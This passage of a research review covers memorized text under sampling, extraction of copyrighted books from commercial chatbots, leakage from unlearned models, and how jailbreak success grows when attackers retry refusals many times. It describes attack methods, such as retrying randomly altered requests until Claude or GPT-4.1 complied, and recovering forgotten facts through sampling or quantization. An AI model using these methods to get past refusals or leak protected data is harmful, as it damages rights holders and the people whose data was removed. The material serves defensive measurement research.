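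1. Start from the prefix and extend it with each of the 40 tokens that top-k sampling allows.
2. Keep the 20 likeliest partial continuations and extend each of them with its own 40 allowed tokens, which gives 800 candidates.
3. Cut the list back to 20 and repeat until the continuations are 50 tokens long, keeping all 800 at the last step.
4. Discard those that are more than five edits from the original and add up the exact probabilities of the rest.

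The total is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of generating a near copy, because every continuation in it is a real near copy with a known probability, and the search may have dropped others. Computing it takes about as much compute as generating 20 samples.

The search finds most of the near-verbatim probability because likely continuations mostly follow the model's top choices. A token that isn't the top choice has a probability of at most one half, so a continuation with ten such tokens has a probability below 0.1%. Any 50-token continuation above that level therefore has at most nine of them. For one *Gatsby* passage with a near-verbatim probability of about 1%, the search found 89% of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples. It is less reliable when the probability is spread across many variants that are each very unlikely.

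Counting near copies also raises the overall extraction rate. On 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, greedy decoding extracted 0.61% exactly. The rate rose to 1.42% when counting every passage with at least a 0.1% probability of being generated exactly, and to at least 2.57% when near copies were included. The rate was close to zero for passages from newer Wikipedia pages, and the few matches there were standard wording that also appeared in older pages.

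### Memorized text that sampling won't reach

The length argument holds for some memorized text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, separate what a model has memorized from what an attacker could realistically extract. To measure how likely an unmemorized passage can be, they pair each book with a newer one by the same author, published after the model's training. For Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, the newer book is *The Secret of Secrets* (2025). They remove the newer book's quotations from older sources and use the highest probability of any remaining passage as the threshold. A passage from the older book counts as memorized only if its probability is above that threshold.

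For Llama 3.1 70B, this threshold was 10⁻²¹, and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* was above it. But an attacker who samples each 50-token suffix up to 100,000 times and wants a 95% chance of success on each could extract only 12.3% of the book exactly, or 18.7% with up to five edits. A passage at the threshold would take about 3 × 10²¹ tries, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at 1,000 queries a second.

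So more than four-fifths of the memorized text was out of reach of exact sampling in this set-up. That share depends on the prompt. All the prefixes here were 50 tokens long, and the *Beloved* results show how much a longer one can help. Beam search helped only a little. It recovered 10.4% of the book exactly and 17.1% with near copies, including about two percentage points that sampling would not have reached in 100,000 tries. Its main advantage was speed, because each suffix took about as much computation as 20 samples.

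This distinction may also matter in copyright cases. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect courts to ask how easy it is to extract a work.

Long copies are also better evidence of memorization than short ones. When Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, greedy decoding completed 7.5% of ten-token suffixes from the training data. The false-positive rate, which they calculated from newer articles, was 1.8%, so ordinary predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. With 50-token suffixes, the extraction rate was 0.74% and the false-positive rate was 0.04%, so predictability could account for only about 5% of it.

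### Books from commercial systems

Users of a commercial chatbot can't run beam search, and the provider has usually trained the model to refuse requests for copyrighted text and may filter its answers. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four such systems in August and September 2025: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They tried to extract 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright in the United States. Most were books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized well.

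The researchers gave each system a short piece of a book's opening and asked it to continue. If it did, they kept asking for more of the book without supplying any more of its text. Gemini and Grok complied at once. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers had tried many randomly altered versions of the request. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| System | Altered requests before it complied | Share of the book extracted | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the continuation requests |
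|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |

Claude also produced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other attempts recovered far less, usually no more than 10% of a book. Even a small percentage can be a lot of text. The 4% from GPT-4.1 was about 3,200 words.

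Ahmed and colleagues requested a limited amount of a book at a time, partly because this avoids the problem of length. The systems could also return to a book after a break. Gemini produced around 60,000 words of *Harry Potter* in passages of at most about 9,000 words, so it must have resumed the text at least six times. Tiwari and Suh found that models rarely recovered from a wrong token within a four-token name, but a long book gives a model far more context from which to recover.

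The companies don't publish their training data, so the researchers needed a strict test for copying. They compared each output with the book and joined matching stretches separated by only a few words. They then counted only passages with at least 100 matching words in the same order as in the book, excluding any words that differed. GPT-4.1 scored zero when it generated a different version of a scene from *A Game of Thrones*, with the right characters and a similar plot. As a control, the researchers tested a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four systems were trained, and none of the systems could continue even its opening.

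The results are not a ranking of the providers, because the researchers adjusted settings such as answer length separately for each system, and most figures come from the single most successful run. The safeguards did behave differently, however. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, while the others usually continued for dozens or hundreds of requests. GPT-4.1 also sometimes granted a request that it had refused earlier. The researchers extracted more text when they started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals.

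These experiments didn't test sampling either, since every run used a temperature of 0. They show what an attacker can do if the provider lets users turn off the deliberate randomness. It is unknown how much less text the experiments would have extracted at a fixed temperature of 1. The Llama results suggest that the reduction would have been small for the best-memorized books, but Llama is a different model without the same safeguards.

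Ahmed and colleagues notified all four companies on September 9, 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By late November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Claude's own interface, though the paper doesn't say the report was the reason. The method still worked on some of the systems when the 90-day notice period ended on December 9.

These experiments don't measure how often ordinary users receive copied text. The researchers picked books they expected to be able to extract and sent up to 1,000 follow-up requests for a single book, which few people would do by accident. Books are also a poor guide to the leakage of rare personal data. The best-memorized books are mostly famous and are quoted many times on other websites, whereas a private address may appear in the training data only once. The Enron emails and the invented passwords in the previous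 section are closer to that case, although the passwords were not rare in the training data.

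## Do models that were made to forget stay silent when sampled many times?

Developers sometimes need to remove something a model has learned, such as a person's private details or a copyrighted book. The surest way is to delete the material from the training data and retrain from scratch, but this is too expensive for a large model. Unlearning methods instead adjust the weights of the trained model. They usually use a forget set of examples, whose answers the model should no longer give, and a retain set, on which it should perform as well as before.

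The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the forget set, so each step makes the correct answers less likely. Too much of this ruins the model, so later methods limit it. GradDiff adds ordinary training on the retain set, and negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens its updates once an answer is much less likely than in the original model. RMU instead scrambles the network's internal activations on the forget set.

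Researchers have mostly tested unlearned models with greedy decoding, because it takes little compute and its repeatable output makes methods easy to compare. But greedy decoding misses an answer that unlearning has only moved from most likely to second most likely, and a chatbot that samples may still give that answer.

### An upper limit on leakage

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, replace the single greedy answer with many sampled ones. They ask a question n times, score each answer for leakage, and calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next answer leaks. The limit holds with confidence 1 − α, whatever the model's output distribution looks like. If none of the n answers leaks, it is

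1 − α^(1/n)

With 1,024 samples and 99% confidence, this is about 0.45%. For graded scores, such as how much an answer's wording overlaps with the correct one, they take the share of samples that leak more than a chosen amount and add √(ln(1/α) / (2n)), which is 4.7 percentage points for the same sample count and confidence.

These limits are on the chance that a single further answer leaks. If that chance were 0.45%, an attacker with 1,000 tries would have a 99% chance of getting at least one leak. So finding no leak in 1,024 samples can't rule out a leak to an attacker who asks about as often as the tester did.

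Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The unlearning appeared to work under greedy decoding, but sampling produced correct answers, and for 38% of the questions the upper limit on leakage was above 10%. A limit that high does not necessarily mean the model leaked, because a small sample also gives a high limit. With 20 samples and no leaks, the limit at 99% confidence would be 21%.

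They also sampled 1,024 answers to one question from TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors. Models with identical greedy scores had very different spreads of sampled answers, so the greedy score was a poor guide to the risk under sampling.

Their remedy has two parts. During unlearning, an extra term in the training objective lowers the entropy of the model's output on the forget set, concentrating the probability on fewer tokens. A small opposite term keeps answers to other questions varied. During generation, the system sets the temperature to 0 whenever the average probability of the top token is above a threshold. As they increased the weight on the entropy term, variation in answers about the forget set fell almost to zero, with little effect on general performance.

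The temperature rule protects by removing randomness. When every sample matches the greedy answer, an attacker gains nothing by asking again, and safety depends entirely on whether that one answer is harmless. The rule also has to run on the operator's server, so someone with the weights can leave it out.

### The expected worst of k answers

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure what an attacker gains by asking k times. If S₁ to S_k are the leakage scores of k independent answers, each between 0 and 1, then

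leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

This is the expected score of the most revealing answer. When each score is yes or no, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k for each question, the same quantity that (n, p)-discoverable extraction uses.

One could estimate it by drawing k answers and taking the highest score, but the result would vary a lot between runs. Reisizadeh and colleagues draw 200 answers per question and average the highest score over every possible group of k. Suppose there are four answers, one of them leaks, and k = 2. Three of the six possible pairs include the leaking answer, so the estimate is 0.5. In general, if c of n answers leak, the estimate is

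1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Graded scores work the same way. If the four scores are 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, the highest scores in the six pairs are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.67.

They applied the measure to three benchmarks. TOFU has 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors, and the model must forget 20 of the authors. MUSE-News has questions about BBC articles, with answers of a few keywords. WMDP has multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and they used the ones on biology.

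For TOFU, a separate language model judges whether an answer implies the correct one. Word overlap, which Scholten and colleagues used, can mislead on this benchmark. For example, one answer said that an author mainly writes fantasy when the correct genre was historical fiction, but it still scored 0.8 out of 1 for overlap because the rest of the sentence matched.

The table shows the chance of at least one leaking answer on TOFU, averaged over the questions, at T = 1 without truncation. BLUR-NPO and LoUK are two more recent unlearning methods.

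| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 64 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 84.4% | 88.6% |
| GradDiff | 26.1% | 57.0% | 78.6% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 69.2% | 74.5% |
| NPO with the entropy term | 24.6% | 51.4% | 71.2% | 76.4% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 49.6% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 20.4% | 48.0% | 60.2% |
| Retrained without the forget set | 16.9% | 38.0% | 56.5% | 62.2% |

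Leakage rises steeply for every model as more answers are sampled. The entropy term used in training didn't help here, but Reisizadeh and colleagues describe testing only that term, not the temperature rule that goes with it.

Averages over single answers hide most of this. The NPO model leaked on 19.0% of questions with greedy decoding and in 20.5% of sampled answers, but the averages are close only because two larger changes nearly cancel. On questions the model had leaked greedily, 62% of sampled answers leaked, while on questions that had looked safe, 11% did. An attacker who can ask again benefits from the 11% and loses little from the drop to 62%.

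Leakage also depended more on top-p than on temperature. With p = 0.2, which makes sampling close to greedy decoding, leakage hardly grew with k on TOFU even at T = 1. With p = 1, it grew even at T = 0.2.

### One token can be enough

Unlearning may suppress only the start of an answer, in which case the model can still produce the whole answer if it is sampled many times. Suppose an answer has six tokens. If the first token has a probability of 1% and each of the other five has 90%, the answer appears about once in 170 samples. If all six had a probability of 1%, it would appear about once in a trillion.

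Reisizadeh and colleagues looked for this pattern by sampling 500 answers per question from an unlearned model. One question was about the cost of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, and the answer the model was supposed to forget was £45.50. The digit 4 had an average probability of 0.18 after the pound sign, and the final 0 had a probability of 0.86 after "£45.5".

The averages for this example come from only two leaking answers, and rising confidence isn't necessarily a sign of memory. A model that had never seen the answer would probably still add a zero after "£45.5", because prices are usually written with two decimal places. Whatever the reason for the confidence, the attacker mainly has to keep sampling until the first few tokens of the answer appear.

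### Training against sampled leaks

RULE, the method that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, uses sampling to find what unlearning missed. On TOFU it works as follows:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method, such as GradDiff.
2. Sample 20 answers to each question in the forget set and five to each question in the retain set.
3. Add the sampled answers that match the correct ones to the set they came from.
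4. Unlearn again with the enlarged sets, then repeat from step 2 until there have been three rounds.

The process took about two hours for a model with 1 billion parameters. With GradDiff as the underlying method, leakage was 0.1% when one answer was sampled, 2.9% with 64 and 4.1% with 128. The model also did slightly better than the original on the retain set. RULE lowers the probability of particular leaking answers, whereas the entropy term is meant to make the output less varied.

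RULE did much worse on MUSE-News. The leakage score, which measures how much of the keyword answer appears, rose from 0.15 with one sampled answer to 0.68 with 128, compared with 0.79 for BLUR-NPO and 0.97 before unlearning. The score on the retain set was 0.20, down from 0.32 in the original model. The gap between the TOFU and MUSE-News results may be partly because RULE trains on TOFU's own test questions, using the same automatic judge that later scores it. For MUSE-News, the researchers generated separate training questions and checked that none overlapped with the test. The TOFU result therefore shows that RULE can suppress known answers to known questions, which is easier than removing the knowledge behind them.

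### Recovered knowledge or a lucky guess?

A correct answer among many samples doesn't prove that the model remembers it. One MUSE-News question asks which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. An NPO model gave an irrelevant answer with greedy decoding but produced the correct number, 669, within 64 samples. A model retrained without the articles to be forgotten did too. Since the question mentions 666, a nearby number is a natural guess. Within 128 samples, the retrained model also correctly stated that Vodafone would cut 11,000 jobs, which it could have guessed or learned from other articles in its training data.

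To tell recovered knowledge from guesses, we need to know how often a model that never saw the forget set answers correctly with the same questions, decoding settings, number of tries and scoring. The paper reports this baseline for TOFU in the last row of the table above. The model was retrained without the forget set, yet its score rises from 16.9% with one answer to 62.2% with 128.

When the number of sampled answers increases from one to 128, NPO's score rises by 54 percentage points, but the retrained model's rises by 45, so guessing could account for most of NPO's increase. At 128 answers, NPO scores 12 points above the retrained model and GradDiff 21 points above it, which suggests that some knowledge survived. BLUR-NPO and LoUK score below the retrained model. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting, but the TOFU averages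 don't show this for BLUR-NPO and LoUK.

Averages can also hide leaks, because a model might reveal some names while avoiding easy guesses on other questions. A better test would compare the two models question by question. For example, the NPO model correctly named an invented author born in Tel Aviv as Moshe Ben-David, while the retrained model's closest answer in 128 samples was Amos Golan. A full name is hard to guess, so this is much better evidence of surviving knowledge than the bus route. The paper gives a few such examples but no count of them. If the secret were a random ten-digit account number, the baseline would be practically zero, so even one correct answer would be strong evidence.

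The other two benchmarks have weaker baselines. For MUSE-News, one chart includes the retrained model, but the table comparing RULE with other methods leaves it out. WMDP has no retrained model at all, and each question has only four options. A model that guesses at random has a 94% chance of choosing the right option at least once in ten tries, while a model that always picks B is right about 25% of the time however many times it is sampled, even though neither has the knowledge being tested. The NPO model's accuracy stayed at 26% at every k, and when the researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option, the model chose it 94% of the time.

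*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) also found a high baseline on TOFU, using a larger model. It asked GPT-4o to judge leakage and told it not to count anything that could plausibly be guessed from the question. A model that had never seen the forget set still leaked on 23.75% of direct questions. For instance, it correctly said that no works by a certain author had become films. The paper attributes this to similarities among the invented authors, which let a model infer some facts about the forgotten ones from those it trained on.

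A score far below the baseline isn't ideal either. RULE's 4.1% means the model avoids right answers that an uninformed model would often guess. If a model never gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question, anyone who notices the pattern can infer it from the wrong one. Refusals can also reveal which questions a model was trained to forget. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tested whether an outsider who sees only the answers can identify those questions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, looking for "I don't know" answers scored 0.88 against an 8-billion-parameter model trained to prefer them and about 0.5 against a retrained model.

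Low leakage in sampled answers also doesn't show that the information has left the weights. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, trained small decoders to read answers from a model's intermediate layers. When asked a MUSE-News question about when a stag party took place, an NPO model answered 2004, but the decoder recovered the correct year, 2005, from an earlier layer. A one-year correction could again easily be a guess, but across three benchmarks the decoders usually recovered more than the models' own answers revealed. This attack requires access to the weights, and limits on sampling don't prevent it.

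### Sampling compared with other recovery methods

In the benchmark *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (August 2026), Qian, Zhang and colleagues compared sampling with two other ways to recover forgotten facts. They applied six unlearning methods to three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books, then counted how many apparently forgotten answers each attack recovered. The sampling attack had only five tries, at T = 0.8 and p = 0.95, and succeeded if any was correct. The quantization attack rounded the weights to 4 bits and took a single greedy answer.

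The table shows the share of answers recovered on direct questions for three of the unlearning methods. Attention shifting trains the model to attend less to important words in the forget set, and PALU flattens the probabilities of the model's top choices at the tokens where a sensitive answer begins.

| Unlearning method | Model | Sampling | Quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2% | 82.3% |
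| NPO | Qwen3 14B | 29.8% | 82.1% |
| Attention shifting | Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% | 55.9% |
| Attention shifting | Qwen3 14B | 96.0% | 79.0% |
| PALU | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| PALU | Qwen3 14B | 51.8% | 51.2% |

Five samples often recovered a large share of the answers, but the rate depended heavily on the method and the model. Sampling was the most effective of the three attacks in six of the 18 combinations, and quantization was the most effective in eight. Quantization can work without any randomness because unlearning often changes the weights by less than one rounding step, so rounding can restore the original values.

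Some of the high recovery rates are based on few answers. Attention shifting reduced the Llama model's accuracy on direct questions by only about 6%, so there was little to recover. It reduced Qwen3 14B's accuracy by 56%, so the 96% recovery rate there is more serious.

Sampling recovered more from indirect questions than from direct ones in 14 of the 18 combinations. Qian and colleagues take this as a sign that unlearning suppresses direct recall but leaves related knowledge in place. Guessing could also explain the gap, because indirect questions can have fewer plausible answers. One of their examples asks for the continent where a man held citizenship instead of the country. Guessing at random among six continents gives a 60% chance of being right at least once in five tries. The benchmark reports no results for a model that never learned the facts, so its recovery rates mix surviving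 knowledge with lucky guesses.

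## Does a randomly varying refusal stop an attacker who asks again?

Safety training makes a model likely to refuse a harmful request on any single try. But a model that samples its answers may refuse a request once and grant it the next time, so an attacker can ask a hundred times and needs only one answer that isn't a refusal.

### How often the decision changes

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 undisguised harmful requests from two standard test sets to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, classified each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

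Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one of these labels. The table shows how often this happened among the five answers at each temperature and among all 20.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
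| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

The changes at T = 0 come partly from rounding noise. At that setting, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to only 154 of the 876 requests. The judge also added noise, because it sampled at its default temperature of 1. It gave different labels to identical answers for nine of those 154 requests.

Many of the changes would be of little use to an attacker. If partial answers count as refusals, the average share of requests whose decision changes falls from 24.9% to 11.4%. The topic also matters. Larsen calls a request unstable if its most common label covers less than 80% of the answers. By that definition, 89% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, compared with 22% of requests about hacking and none of those about self-harm.

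Larsen also estimated how many tries an attacker would need. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, the model complied fully at least once. Among those 454, the median expected wait for the first compliance was two tries. A wait of two tries means that the model complied about half the time, so these were mostly requests that it often granted anyway. For the other 87% of combinations, 20 answers are too few to rule out success, because a request with a 10% chance on each try still has a 12% chance of 20 failures in a row.

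### When the average hides the risk

Larsen found that full compliance was least common at the highest temperature, at 3.0% of answers, which seems to favour randomness. Larsen suggests that high-temperature answers may be less coherent and fail to engage with the request, in which case the lower rate doesn't reflect better safety. Another possible reason is that a higher temperature makes a model's less likely decision more common, whether that decision is to comply or to refuse. A model that nearly always grants some requests at T = 0 will refuse them more often at T = 1, which lowers the average compliance rate even if the model refuses other requests less reliably.

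An attacker who can retry cares about how many requests succeed at least once, and this number can rise while the average success rate per try stays the same. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 decoding settings and sampled 49 answers to each request under each setting. The average success rate of a single answer stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature and with looser top-k and top-p limits. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, but others went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

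Suppose one request succeeds 40% of the time and another never does, for an average of 20%. After 49 tries at each, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded with the first but can't have succeeded with the second. If more randomness changes the chances to 30% and 10%, the average is still 20%, but 49 tries at each now give the attacker a better than 99% chance of succeeding with both.

A majority vote over several answers can hide the same risk. Larsen found that a single answer from Llama matched the majority of five 98.7% of the time at T = 0 and 90.3% at T = 1. He recommends drawing more samples at higher temperatures. More samples make the majority label more reliable, but a request that the model refuses four times in five is still labeled a refusal, even though an attacker needs only five tries on average to get past it.

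### How success grows with the number of tries

If every request had the same chance of succeeding on each try, the repeated-trials formula would describe how the overall success rate grows with more tries. In practice, easy requests succeed early, and further growth in the success rate depends on how many very hard requests remain. Researchers disagree about how to model these hard requests.

In 2024, John Hughes and colleagues described an attack that makes small random changes to a request until one version works. They found that its success approximately followed a power law:

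−ln(ASR@N) ≈ c × N^(−b)

ASR@N, the attack success rate at N, is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N tries succeeds, and c and b are constants fitted to the data. When ASR@N is close to 1, the left side nearly equals the share of requests for which all N tries fail, so that share shrinks by the same factor each time N grows tenfold.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive a similar law from differences between requests. They assume that each request has a fixed chance of success per try, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. Averaging over the requests gives, for large N,

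ASR@N ≈ 1 − (Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)) × N^(−a)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The exponent a reflects how many requests have a chance close to zero. The more of these there are, the smaller a is and the more slowly the remaining requests give way.

The Beta model, fitted to 100 tries at each of 159 requests, predicted success at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points across 12 combinations of attack, target model and judge. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the repeated-trials formula, was off by an average of 12.04 points. It gives a request that failed 100 times no chance of success, although the true chance may be one in 200 per try. For example, random changes to letters and capitalization succeeded on 92.6% of requests to GPT-4.1-mini within 1,000 tries. The Beta model had predicted 89.4%, and the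 simpler method 77.2%.

Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text were less effective than prompts from a model trained to write attacks on the first try, but more effective by the 15th.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that success doesn't follow a fixed power law. In this model, adapted from physics, each request has a barrier E, and an average try succeeds with probability e^(−E). The barriers roughly follow a normal distribution, which makes extremely hard requests rarer than a Beta distribution does. Each tenfold increase in tries therefore succeeds on a larger fraction of the remaining requests than the last.

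The next table compares the two models. It starts from Biroli's fitted values for the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an average barrier of 4.40 with a standard deviation of 1.76. The Beta column uses the Beta distribution (a = 0.46, b = 13.1) that matches the results from those values at 10 and 100 tries. The second column shows the results if every request had that distribution's average chance, 3.4% per try.

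| Tries | Requests left if all are equally hard | Requests left, Beta model | Requests left, barrier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 77% | 77% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 13% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 5% | 0.4% |

The Beta and barrier models agree up to 100 tries but differ by a factor of about ten by 10,000 tries. A developer who tests with 100 tries and assumes a power law could therefore underestimate the risk from a very persistent attacker.

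Biroli tested the predictions on two Qwen models, using up to 10,000 altered versions of each of 400 requests. When fitted on at most 100 versions per request, the barrier model's predictions of the share of requests left were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 on one Qwen model and 1.9 on the other for the Beta model. On the smaller Qwen model, the two were equally accurate up to about 300 tries, after which less than 0.1% of requests remained, so the difference matters little in practice for that model. Nine of Feng and colleagues' 12 predictions for 1,000 tries were slightly too low and only two were too high, which also suggests that success grows faster than their model assumes.

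Other researchers have reported that the share of requests that have not yet succeeded eventually starts to fall exponentially. Biroli attributes this to the limited size of the test sets. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once the others have almost certainly succeeded, the curve depends on that request alone. The exponential decline starts later in a larger set.

Under both distributions, every request also has some chance of success. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that a single Beta distribution fitted its data badly because many requests never succeeded in 100 tries, so it added a separate group of requests with exactly zero chance of success. In that case, the attack success rate would level off below 100% however long the attacker continued. But 100 failures aren't enough to tell whether the chance is zero or just small, and when a model samples, only truncation with top-k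 or top-p can make it exactly zero.

### Asking again or changing the request

In these scaling experiments, the attacker changed the request on each try, so the results don't come from decoding randomness alone. Biroli separated the effect of changing the request from the effect of decoding randomness by drawing up to 300 answers to each altered version. Some versions were much more likely to work than others, and repeated answers to the same version all had that version's chance of success.

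Suppose half of all versions of a request succeed 20% of the time and the other half never do. An attacker who picks one version at random and sends it ten times has a 45% chance of success. Sending ten different versions once each raises the chance to 65%. For a given number of answers, new versions are always at least as effective as repeats. In the barrier model fitted to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, repeats begin to bring diminishing returns after about six answers.

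Greedy decoding therefore offers limited protection against repeated attempts. It makes repeating an identical request pointless, but an attacker can still vary the output by rewording the request, as in the book-extraction experiments at temperature 0.

### What temperature does to hard requests

The barrier model also predicts how temperature changes the chance of success. For one answer to one version of a request, the probability is

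p(T) = e^(−α − η/T)

The barrier has two parts. Temperature doesn't affect α, which depends on the request. The other part, η, depends on the version, and sampling overcomes it more easily at higher temperatures. At T = 1, the formula gives η = −ln p(1) − α. Substituting this into the formula for any other temperature gives

p(T) = e^(−α(1−1/T)) × p(1)^(1/T)

So if α is known, success at one temperature determines success at all others. The table shows this for a hard request and an easier one, both with α = 2.

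| Temperature | Hard request | Average tries for the hard request | Easier request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0007 | 1,350 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.024 | 42 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 27 | 0.12 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 nearly quadruples the chance for the hard request but raises the chance for the easier one by less than a fifth. So under this model, more randomness helps the attacker most with the requests the language model refuses most reliably. Neither probability can exceed e^(−2), or about 0.135, because temperature doesn't change α.

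Biroli tested the equation on 100 requests to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using data at T = 1 to predict success at temperatures of 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5. The errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than those of a simpler rule, p(T) = p(1)^(1/T), which applies temperature to the whole barrier. For the hard request in the table, the simpler rule would give 0.0001 at T = 0.5 and 0.1 at T = 2, so it exaggerates the effect of both lowering and raising the temperature.

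The values for T = 2 extrapolate beyond the tested range, and the equation probably fails at high temperatures. It has no term for loss of coherence, so it predicts that success keeps rising even when the model produces nonsense. Success probably peaks at some temperature and then falls, as with some memorized texts, because a harmful answer has to stay coherent long enough to be useful. The answers in Biroli's tests stopped at 96 tokens, which left little room for them to become incoherent.

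The study also tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the altered versions came from adding noise to the numbers that represent the words inside the model, which requires access to the weights. The barrier model also fitted a smaller test that changed the text itself. Biroli chose the amount of noise so that a typical request would succeed on 1% to 5% of tries. The single-try rates therefore partly reflect that choice, and they don't show how easily an ordinary user could break these models.

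### What counts as a success

All these curves depend on a judge, usually another language model, that labels answers as harmful or not. Biroli's main judge, Granite Guardian, flagged 4.4% of the answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, while a second judge, from the HarmBench test set, flagged 0.3% of the same answers. In a blind audit of 500 answers, people agreed with 14% of Granite's flags and 79% of HarmBench's.

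Most of the responses that Granite labeled as jailbreaks on that model were therefore not harmful, and the success rates based on its labels are far too high. With the stricter labels, the barrier model still predicted success at up to 10,000 tries more accurately than the Beta model or a plain power law. But the language models also seemed more resistant under those labels, with up to 43 of the 400 requests never succeeding. By Granite's labels, every request to the 3B model succeeded at least 90 times.

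*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the judge can matter. The researchers sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times, always in the original wording. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally. They counted a request as broken if at least one answer to it passed the check.

| Check | One answer | 100 answers |
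|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase from a fixed list | 0% | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B, scoring how specific and convincing the answer is | 0% | 50% |
| Informal review by one of the researchers | Not reported | About 42% |

The 100% in the first row includes some answers that gave no harmful help. They contained no refusal phrase because they were incoherent strings of words related to the request. The Qwen3 judge and the informal review largely agreed about which requests had succeeded, which makes their lower figures more credible. But the review relied on one person's subjective criteria, and nobody validated the Qwen3 judge for this experiment.

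Even the lowest estimate means the model complied with about 21 of the 50 requests, though it had refused all of them when asked once. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers rare rather than rule them out, but they leave open how many of the extra successes are incoherent answers that the judge wrongly counted. Llama 2 is an old, small model, so newer systems may behave very differently.

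When an attack is repeated, even a judge that seems accurate on single answers can greatly overstate the attack's success rate. Suppose a model always refuses, but the judge independently misclassifies 1% of refusals as compliance. The measured success rate is about 1% after one try. After 100 tries per request, it is about 63%, because the judge has wrongly flagged at least one answer to that share of the requests.

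Judges can also distort comparisons between models. Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected single-try rate as

measured rate = TPR × s + FPR × (1 − s)

Here s is the true success rate, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. In one of their examples, two models have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. For the first model, it catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, so the measured success rate is 60%. For the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The second model looks safer only because the judge misses more of its harmful answers and wrongly flags fewer of its harmless ones.

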